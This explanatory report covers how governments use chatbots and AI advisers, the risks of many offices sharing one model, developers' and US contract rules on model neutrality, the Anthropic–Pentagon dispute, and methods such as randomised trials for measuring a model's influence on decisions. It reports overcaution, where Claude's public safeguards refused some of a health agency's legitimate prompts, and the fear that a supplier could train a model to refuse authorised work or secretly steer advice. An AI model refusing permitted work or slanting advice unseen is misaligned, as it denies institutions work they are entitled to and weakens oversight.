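Very little is known about how political leaders use chatbots, and what they say about it can be hard to reconcile with the official record. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses AI chatbots, Claude in particular, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot unstructured ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three of its own, and thinks about the result, usually repeating this for four or five rounds.

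AlgorithmWatch then filed a freedom of information request for the prompts he had written as minister. According to Marsh, his ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in that role. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär.

Wildberger and his ministry could both be telling the truth if the ministry regards his chats as private thinking. But the ideas he spends two hours a day developing presumably affect what he asks his officials to do. If a conversation counts as official only when it produces a document, a freedom of information request won't reveal most of the influence described in this section. Asking for extra ideas, as he does, may be a fairly good habit, since new considerations seem to have helped people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, but asking for objections would help more.

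Merz, now chancellor, has described trying an AI tool on his government's "active pension" legislation. He was astonished by what it offered, "even down to specific wording", but didn't name the tool or say whether any of the wording reached the bill.

New Scientist obtained seven ChatGPT prompts that Peter Kyle wrote when he was Britain's technology secretary. He asked which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" meant and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The first two questions are harmless enough. The third was a request to explain a policy problem, and a minister who accepts the first explanation he reads may choose his policy to fit it. The government has since refused broader requests for prompts as "vexatious".

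### Did a chatbot set America's tariffs?

The best-known claim about a chatbot's influence on a government is unproven. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that varied by country, and observers worked out the formula behind many of them: the US goods deficit with a country, divided by US goods imports from that country, then halved. If the United States bought $10 billion of goods from a country and sold it $4 billion, the deficit would be $6 billion, the ratio 60% and the tariff 30%.

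People soon found that several chatbots suggested much the same formula when asked how to eliminate trade deficits. It seems to Marsh that officials took the formula from a chatbot, though he admits that this can't be proved.

The similarity is weak evidence that officials used a chatbot. Dividing the deficit by imports is one of the first things a person in a hurry might try, so officials and chatbots could have arrived at it separately. People also tested the chatbots after the announcement, when they knew what answer they were looking for. Officials' drafts or chat logs might settle the question, but none has become public. The chatbots' answers also included warnings that the formula was simplistic and risky, so if officials did use one, they ignored part of its advice.

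### AI systems with a formal position

Three governments have gone further and given an AI system a title:

| System | Position | Who can overrule it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Artificial Intelligence System, United Arab Emirates | Advisory member of the cabinet | The ministers, who make the decisions | Announced in June 2025, to start in January 2026 |
| SKAI, Kazakhstan | Voting member of the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund | The other directors, who can outvote it | Announced in October 2025 |
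| Diella, Albania | Minister of state, with a role in public procurement | The officials who sign the contracts | Procurement role still in development in September 2026 |

The Emirati government said it intended its system to analyse decisions as ministers made them, provide technical advice, and join the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. Finding out whether the system has changed any decision would require records of what it recommended and what ministers were planning to do beforehand, which cabinets tend to keep secret.

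SKAI's vote will rarely decide anything by itself. On a board with eight other members, it would matter only when they split four to four, and boards usually try to agree before they vote. Any influence SKAI has is more likely to come from its analysis. A formal seat might give that analysis extra weight, because a director who votes against it and then loses the fund's money can expect to be asked why. Bail judges face the same pressure when they are given a recommendation.

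Diella, the best documented of the three, began as a chatbot that helped Albanians use the government's online services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a minister, using a presidential decree that, according to Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025), authorised him to set up a virtual ministry. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a law firm's summary of the announcement, describes a plan for Diella to assess every bid for a public contract independently and keep the process free of corruption.

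A year later, the project had barely started. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that Diella has no staff, building or budget. The head of Albania's procurement agency told journalists that the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been finished, so Diella has probably not decided any tenders.

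The government hasn't abandoned the plan. The Media and Information Agency's undated notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, says the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. In November 2026 Diella presented a new centralised purchasing model in a video message, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. When Rama presented the same model, he announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes his promise that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand.

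People would still control much of the outcome. An analyst quoted in Kosovo Online's *Avatar modeled after an actress becomes part of the Albanian cabinet* points out that officials sign the final decisions, and that someone could manipulate the system through the documents they feed into it. This matters because prosecutors suspect that managers of the state agency that runs Diella rigged tenders for a criminal group, though IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports that Diella's own development was not among the suspect contracts.

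Suppose a corrupt official writes a specification for office computers that only one company can meet. Diella could score every bid without favouritism, and that company would still win. A losing bidder who checked the scoring by hand would find that Diella had applied the specification correctly.

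## One supplier's model in many offices

Few companies can train a leading LLM, so unconnected ministries, courts and firms can end up relying on the same one. They then tend to make the same mistakes, and an outsider, such as the supplier, can change the advice they all get.

### Three reviewers, one mistake

Suppose three officials check every benefit claim, and each misses a given fault 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it in 0.1% of cases (0.1³). If all three rely on one model that misses it 10% of the time, that rate can reach 10%. It will be lower if some of them also read the file themselves.

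The same arithmetic applies to someone who goes from one institution to the next. Suppose 1,000 people deserve a loan, and each of three lenders wrongly rejects 100 of them. If the lenders' errors are independent, about one person is rejected by all three, but if they share a model, it could be 100 people. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this pattern *outcome homogenization*. None of the lenders would notice it, because each one's error rate is 10% either way.

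### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that a shared algorithm can leave firms worse off even when it is more accurate than their own staff. Monoculture is a farming term for growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. In the paper's model, two firms take turns hiring from the same applicants. Each firm can have its own staff rank the applicants or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

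In an invented example, three people apply to two firms, and one applicant is outstanding. Each firm hires one person, and a coin toss decides which firm picks first. Each firm's staff rank the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. Neither the staff nor the algorithm can distinguish between the other two applicants.

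If both firms use their own staff, the firm that picks first hires her 60% of the time. Otherwise it hires one of the other two candidates, and the second firm's staff rank her above the remaining candidate 70% of the time (60% plus half of 20%). She gets a job in 60% + 40% × 70% = 88% of cases. If both firms use the algorithm, she gets a job whenever it ranks her first or second, which is 85% of the time.

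| | Firm A hires her | Firm B hires her | Either hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own staff | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Only A uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up worse off than if neither had.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the staff are, some more accurate algorithm produces this result. The proof assumes that the two firms' staff make independent errors and that a firm benefits when its rival ranks applicants less accurately. It also assumes that when the firms' rankings disagree about who is best, a firm still does better with its own first choice than with its second. The theorem doesn't show that every more accurate algorithm has this effect. In the example, an algorithm that ranked the outstanding applicant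 last less than 12% of the time would beat two independent sets of staff.

Of these conditions, I most doubt that independence holds in practice. If both firms' staff favour the same three universities, they already share many of their errors, so switching to one algorithm does less harm.

Other models of hiring are more reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice in their own interest, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that kind of market. It leaves open whether this holds in other models. Overall welfare is also a total, so it can stay high even if every firm rejects the same applicant.

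### Do different models make different mistakes?

An office could try to avoid shared errors by using another supplier's model for its second opinion. How much this helps depends on how often the two models fail on the same cases.

*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five LLMs the same everyday calculation problems and measured whether they succeeded and failed on the same ones. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's failures don't help predict another's, and 1 would mean that the two models always fail together. The highest correlation was 0.65, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which come from different companies in different countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash had lower correlations with most of the others, from about 0.38 to 0.54.

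If two models each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation r, then

chance that both miss it = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The table applies this to a 10% error rate, which is an illustration and not ORCA's own figure:

| Correlation | Both models miss the fault |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.38 | 4.4% |
| 0.65 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 10% |

A second model still helps at 0.65, but it removes only about a third of the misses, when an independent one would remove nine-tenths.

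Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but the correlation was 0.78 on the 414 questions that passed a check for this. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

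The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. That comparison is rough because nearly everyone gets a surprising event wrong in the same direction, so a set of questions with many surprises will produce high correlations among people too. A fairer test would have people answer the same 568 questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a stricter measure for multiple-choice questions, namely how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. An official who compares two models' outputs can see a problem when their wrong answers differ, but a shared wrong answer looks like confirmation. The overlap was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so an office that replaces both its models with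 more accurate ones may get fewer errors but a larger share that its cross-check can't catch.

### The case for sharing

Variation among human decision-makers can also be unfair, because two claimants with identical facts can get different decisions when different people handle their files. A shared model could reduce this inconsistency, but whether that is an improvement depends on the model, since it could treat everyone consistently badly.

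Sharing a model also makes its faults cheaper to find and fix. If 50 offices use 50 different tools, each tool needs its own audit, and many small offices will never do one. If they all use the same model, one well-funded audit can help every office, and so can one correction.

But the audit covers only what the offices share. If one office adds a system prompt, an audit done with neutral instructions doesn't apply to that office's recommendations. The audit also goes out of date when the developer releases a new version of the model. The best arrangement is probably a common audit of the model, separate checks on each office's instructions, and some cases that people decide without the model, because people make different errors.

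### Who can change the advice

An office can keep its staff, rules and caseload the same and still start getting different advice:

| Who makes the change | How | What the office might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and releases new versions | Different answers to the same question |
| Deployer or reseller | Edits the system prompt or adds filters | Often nothing, unless it can read the prompt |
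| Government | Sets conditions for buying models | New contract terms, or the loss of a product |

The advice can also vary with who is asking, though in that case the person has at least typed something different. Someone who controls the training or the system prompt could also deliberately steer the advice an institution gets and hide the steering.

Most changes have more mundane causes. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude, Anthropic's LLM, refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and safeguards that Anthropic had designed for the general public interfered with the agency's work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the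 record suggests malice or negligence.

How much a developer can do after delivery depends on how the model is installed. Anthropic makes a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security customers. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no back door into the model once it's running in a national security system. One safeguard in Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't block anything. The company's influence there comes from how it trained the model and what the contract allows.

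### The developers' own rules

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. The two are similar on politics. OpenAI wants its models to take an objective point of view by default and never to pursue an agenda of their own. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to find Claude fair, and tells it to avoid volunteering political opinions. But Anthropic lets deployers change this default, for instance to have Claude write one-sided arguments for debate practice. So an official who knows that a model is neutral by default still needs to know what instructions are in the system prompt.

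The companies differ more on helping people concentrate power. Anthropic tells Claude never to help anyone, including Anthropic, try to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. It lists questions for judging legitimacy, such as whether the process is fair, whether courts or voters can still check the result, and whether the action depends on secrecy. In its September 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI instead made commitments about how its models are used. It said they should never facilitate mass surveillance, and that it would not allow people to use them to erode participation in civic processes.

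Suppose an official asks for help drafting a decree to postpone an election. This might be lawful and sensible after an earthquake. Anthropic's questions would help a model distinguish that case from a power grab, but the model would still have to judge facts that the official supplies. If every ministry uses the same model, they all depend on the same judgment. That could prevent people planning a coup from getting the documents they need, or delay a legitimate government in an emergency.

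These documents describe what the developers intend, but a model may behave differently. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so parts of it may not apply to a version built for government.

### What "unbiased AI" means in a US contract

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for the LLMs federal agencies buy. *Truth-seeking* requires the models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

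That exception makes disclosure important, and Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies what to request. Vought directs OMB, and his memo applies to all LLMs that agencies buy, except in national security systems, where he only encourages it. Every supplier must provide:

- its acceptable use policy;
- a summary of the model, the whole system or the training data, which often covers known risks and test scores;
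- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

An agency that wants more information can ask about system prompts, content filters, tests for political bias, training done abroad and changes to comply with foreign regulations. It can also ask a reseller what it has added to the developer's model. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that training produces.

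System prompts are in the optional part of the memo's list. An agency could follow the memo and never see the system prompts that shape the answers its staff get, although they are one of the easiest places to introduce a slant. Hickok (2026) also criticises the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

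The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, spent most of 2026 writing a standard contract clause. Its March draft went well beyond neutrality. According to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*, the draft would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred models from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies.

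The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, is milder on neutrality. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that suppliers must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told FedScoop that this phrase isn't defined well enough and could mean very different things to different people. The clause overrides a supplier's own terms where the two conflict, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

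The clause also gives a supplier seven days to tell the government about a material change to its model that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs less accurate. This is useful, but it doesn't seem to cover a change that alters decisions without making the model worse. If a new version recommended refusing 230 claims out of 1,000 instead of 200, with the same overall accuracy, the supplier might reasonably think it had nothing to report.

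Government-enforced neutrality rules could expose a developer's hidden slant, but they also give the politicians in office financial influence over what counts as a slant. If a developer changes its main model to keep federal contracts, the change could affect schools, newspapers and foreign ministries that use the same model.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, had used Claude for some time before its dispute with Anthropic. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

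That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business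 with the company.

An office that used Claude to summarise pension files could therefore have lost access to it over a disagreement about weapons. This is another risk of sharing a supplier. A backup model from a different supplier would help even if it made many of the same mistakes.

The government's strongest argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argues that a supplier can decline the government's business but can't embed itself in military systems and keep what a fellow it quotes calls "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic replies that it was describing the limits of its product, and that the department was free to buy another. Both arguments seem right to me only up to a point. It's clear from the sources that a contract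 restriction binds a customer who has agreed to it, but it doesn't follow from either argument that a customer must agree or that a refusal makes the supplier dangerous.

The two courts that have ruled reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also accepted that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes.

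On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but thought the law depended on what the company does, not why.

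The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Lin's findings about back doors concern what Anthropic can do to a model after delivery, while Katsas was worried about what it might build into one beforehand. A supplier can shape a model in training even if it can't control the model after delivery. But every developer shapes its model in training, so Katsas's reasoning could apply to any supplier that openly refuses some uses. Other suppliers might then keep quiet about the uses they would refuse.

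On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The September ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using it.

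## Measuring and monitoring a model's influence

When a supplier updates a model, or an office swaps one model for another, the office needs to know whether its decisions have changed. To find out, it has to estimate what officials would have decided without the model. The cheapest methods guess at this, while better ones use cases in which officials decided without seeing the model's output.

### Override logs

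An override log records the tool's recommendation and the official's decision in each case. Keeping one takes little extra work, since case-management software often stores both already. The log can reveal a sudden change, such as overrides falling from 20% to 5% after a new manager arrives, or an official who has never overridden the tool. But it doesn't record what officials would have decided without the tool.

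A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how much this matters. The county's court tested the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor pretrial tool, by hiding its output in about half of bail hearings. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compare decisions and recommendations in the first 1,891 cases. The choice was between cash bail and a "signature bond", which is a promise to return to court:

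| | Output hidden | Output shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail overall | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

An ordinary log would contain only the right-hand column, where officials agreed with the tool about 75% of the time. That figure overstates the tool's influence, because officials agreed with it 70% of the time when they couldn't see its output. Showing the output raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

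The overall bail rate misleads in the other direction. It barely moved, because officials demanded cash more often when the tool recommended it and somewhat less often when it didn't, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out. (The shift towards leniency is small enough to be chance.)

### Asking for a view first

An office can require officials to enter a provisional decision before they see the software's output and a final decision afterward. If an official enters "pay", sees a recommendation to refuse and then refuses, the tool probably changed the outcome. The videotaped meetings in Douglas County worked roughly this way, and without them no one would know about the two decisions that changed there.

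Writing down a provisional view can make an official reluctant to abandon it, in which case the office will measure less influence than the tool has in normal use. An official who knows that a recommendation is coming may also give the provisional view little thought, in which case the office will measure too much influence. The office can avoid both problems by keeping this step permanently, so that the measurements describe how it actually works. But this doesn't help if an LLM wrote the summary on which the official based the provisional view.

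### Cases near a threshold

An office can also compare cases scored just above and just below a threshold, as Albright did with Kentucky's bail records. The comparison requires only the exact scores, the threshold in force at the time and the decisions, so an outsider can do it years later.

If a tool recommends refusing claims that score above 0.5, comparing claims just above and just below that threshold measures the effect of the recommendation on claims close to 0.5. It doesn't show the effect on a claim that scores 0.9, or the effect of having the tool at all, since officials saw its output for claims on both sides of the threshold. The comparison is also unreliable if staff can adjust the scores. A clerk who wants to pay a claim might leave out a fact to lower its score from 0.51 to 0.49, so an unusual number of claims just below the threshold is a warning sign.

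Researchers sometimes use a staggered roll-out, comparing offices that already have a tool with offices still waiting for it. This measures the effect of the whole tool, but it is less reliable if the most enthusiastic offices get it first.

### Hiding the output at random

With randomised withholding, the software produces an output for every case, but officials see it for only a random share of them. Because the share is random, the two groups of cases should be alike on average, and a difference in decisions between them estimates the software's influence.

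Dane County did this simply. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, explain that a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived and staff calculated scores for all of them. Staff gave the scores to the judicial officer, known as a commissioner, only if the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't see which number was coming next, so they couldn't steer a case into one group. In both groups the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

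The trial ran from 2017 to the end of 2019, and researchers then tracked outcomes for two years. The tool moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations, according to the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024). Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners gave a signature bond to 45% when they had the scores and 58% when they didn't. Most of that shift was to bail of $500 or less. The prosecution and defence lawyers had the scores in the same half of cases as the commissioners, so the figures include any effect on what the lawyers argued.

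The tool did not produce the hoped-for benefits. New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it, and violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly. Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores separated risky defendants from safe ones poorly in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If the second explanation is right, even an excellent tool could have achieved very little. Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research in *Man and machine* and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

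Randomly withholding a model's output can understate its influence. A commissioner who sees the scores in half of her cases may learn how the tool ranks people and apply that knowledge to the other half. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that a score in one case didn't affect decisions in others. They make this more plausible by using only each person's first arrest in the study, but that can't prevent a commissioner from learning how the tool generally ranks people. An office that suspects such learning could hide all the output from some teams for a few months.

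### Outcomes that nobody can observe

It is harder to find out whether a tool improves decisions than whether it changes them. As in Angelova and colleagues' bail study, nobody sees what would have happened after a more lenient decision, so the number of people in each group who had to pay unnecessarily is unknown.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment still makes it possible to estimate the *difference* between the groups. Some share of defendants would commit no new crime if they got a signature bond, and that share should be the same in both groups. Each of these people either gets a signature bond, which is the right decision, or has to pay, which is a mistake. If the tool increases the first number by one, it must reduce the second by one. The outcomes in the 2020 draft, which the researchers later updated slightly, can serve as an example:

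| | Output hidden | Output shown | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (mistake) | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new crime (correct) | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 |
| Cash bail, but no new crime if given a signature bond (mistake) | unknown | unknown | −0.7 |

Together, the two kinds of mistake fell by slightly under two points, which could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in the error rate with the updated data. Adding the two kinds of mistake treats them as equally bad, so someone who thinks needless bail is twice as harmful as a new crime would count the last row twice.

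They also asked how the tool would do with no human involved. Random assignment gives only a range here, because when the tool recommended release and the commissioner demanded cash, nobody saw how people would have behaved if released without cash bail. The range was still narrow enough to show that the tool would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the humans did. Llama 3, an LLM given the same information, would have done so too.

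This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that most judges in another city did worse than an algorithm. The two studies covered different places and tools, and they also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the judges and the algorithm ranked defendants. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and officials imposed it in 25%, and the tool's extra harshness counted against it. A tool that ranks defendants well but has a harsh threshold could therefore do better than judges in the first kind of comparison and worse in the second.

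### How many cases a test needs

Small trials often miss real effects. Suppose an office refuses 20% of claims without a model and wants to know whether the model raises this to 25%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (the "power" of the test), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model has no effect. The number of cases it needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

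where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 is the value for a two-sided 5% error rate and 0.84 the value for 80% power. Here that gives

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

so the office needs about 2,180 cases in total. An office with 200 claims a month would take eleven months. Detecting a rise to 22.5% would require about 4,200 cases in each group, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number.

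The groups can differ in size. If the office hides the output in only one case in ten, it needs about 570 cases with the output hidden, but 5,700 in total. That suits a benefits agency with a huge caseload, which can hide the output in a small share of cases all year and notice when the model's influence changes.

### When hiding the output is fair

A person's liberty or income may depend on which group their case falls into. The Associated Press (2019) described a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases. The commissioner called it a close call and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond. If the case number had been odd, the commissioner would not have had an assessment.

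James Greiner, one of the trial's leaders, argues in Harvard Law Today's *Transforming law into a science* that judges and lawyers should rely more on randomised trials and less on anecdote, as medicine learned to do. The argument is strongest when nobody knows whether a tool helps, because the people in the hidden group then aren't clearly losing anything, and they get the same kind of hearing that everyone got before the tool arrived. In Dane County, neither group did detectably better.

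The case for withholding a model's output from some officials is much weaker when the output contains a fact that the office has a duty to consider. If software finds a medical certificate that was missing from a claimant's file, hiding it for the sake of an experiment would be indefensible. The office could show the certificate to every official and randomise only the recommendation. Someone outside the team should also check the results as they come in and have the power to stop the trial if one group is clearly being harmed.

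A court can announce that the experiment is under way, but defendants must not know whether the commissioner saw their score, since that knowledge might affect their behaviour.

The county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody. The final results came four years later. The county therefore extended the tool to all of these defendants before it knew whether the tool helped, and it lost the comparison group, whose assessments had been hidden, that could have shown whether the tool's influence was changing.

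### Testing a language model's answers

Offices can test the influence of an LLM's advice by withholding it from some staff at random. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) randomly assigned 3,793 British and American adults to four groups. One got no AI advice, one had to click for it, one saw it by default, and one saw advice that encouraged reflection. The advice could reduce some common biases, but the effect depended on the bias and on how the advice was designed. The participants judged invented scenarios online, but an agency could randomly assign its own staff to the same four groups.

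LLMs also need tests that scoring tools don't, because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. A tester should first run the same file many times unchanged to see how much the answer varies, then change one thing, such as the claimant's name, the order of the options or the wording of the request. If an LLM recommends refusal in 6 of 20 runs under one name and 12 of 20 under another, the difference could still be luck, but the same gap across 200 files would not be.

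Marsh automated tests of this kind, using both LLMs and people to assess the answers. He cites research suggesting that asking chatbots to be more concise can make them less accurate, so even harmless-looking wording is worth testing. These tests show whether the output depends on something it shouldn't, but not whether an official would have followed that output.

To connect a model's outputs with decisions, an office has to store the prompt, the answer, the official's edits and the version of the model. As a measure of the model's influence, edits have the same weakness as overrides. An official may leave a draft unchanged because it is good, and can rewrite every sentence while keeping the model's choice of topics.

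An office can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones. Suppose it puts 50 mistakes into AI summaries of closed cases, and reviewers catch 30, or 60%. If the same reviewers find 12 genuine errors, there were probably about 20 (12 / 0.6), and they missed about eight. This assumes that genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. They may well be harder, so the office should plant omissions as well as false statements. It should also keep planted errors out of live cases, where a missed one could cause someone to lose a payment.

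The timing of the test matters. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes Spatola's own research, in which direct answers from an AI system were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made people less able to detect even obvious errors. Reviewers who catch every error in their first week may therefore miss many after six months of good summaries.

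After each model update or change to the system prompt, the office should rerun a fixed set of closed cases and compare the answers one by one, because totals can hide changes in individual cases. If the old and new versions each recommend refusing 200 claims out of 1,000, but only 140 of those claims are refused by both, then 120 people would get different advice while the refusal rate stayed at 20%.

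### A trial in Colorado before use

Colorado's labour department tested an LLM tool before using it on live unemployment claims. When a claimant and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator writes follow-up questions to one or both. The tool suggests topics, then drafts the questions. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with eight adjudicators and 200 past claims. Four adjudicators worked on each claim, two with the tool and two without. The adjudicators alternated between weeks with and without the tool, starting with one or the other at random, and produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers compared drafts without knowing which had been written with the tool.

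All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of four seconds per draft, a statistically insignificant difference, and reviewers showed no clear preference for the drafts written with its help. For complicated claims, the time spent editing cancelled out the time saved on writing.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed this. In 54% of comparisons, the reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to the ones the department had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. A department might have bought the tool on this evidence, though with only 90 comparisons even that difference could be chance. However, drafts that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial also beat the originals, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been unusually good, they had no backlog to clear, and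 they knew that researchers were watching.

The edit logs are somewhat encouraging. Adjudicators used the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded almost all of it only 1% of the time, and reviewers preferred the edited versions to the raw ones. But the tool also made questionnaires longer, from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3, which means more work for claimants. Finding this increase required a comparison with drafts written without the tool, because the logs alone couldn't show it.

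Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find new topics, and their drafts improved a lot with it. Magesh and colleagues suggest that it might narrow the gap between stronger and weaker staff. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two people. The trial also covered only the questions, so it doesn't show whether the tool would change who gets benefits.

### What one reviewer can't see

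If ten councils ask the same LLM how to bring empty homes back into use, all ten papers may leave out the same option. Marsh warns that apparent consensus in government may come from chatbots giving similar answers, and that checking outputs one at a time can't detect this.

Detecting whether a model makes offices decide more alike requires comparing their decisions. A central body could send the same closed cases to several offices and measure how often they reach the same decision with and without the model. More agreement can be good or bad, so some of the cases need to contain known mistakes, to show whether the offices agree on the wrong answer more often when they use the model.

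The body would also need to know which offices to compare. A register could tell it, if it contained the right information:

| What each office records | What a central body could notice |
|---|---|
| Model, version and date of each update | Several offices' decisions shifting in the same week |
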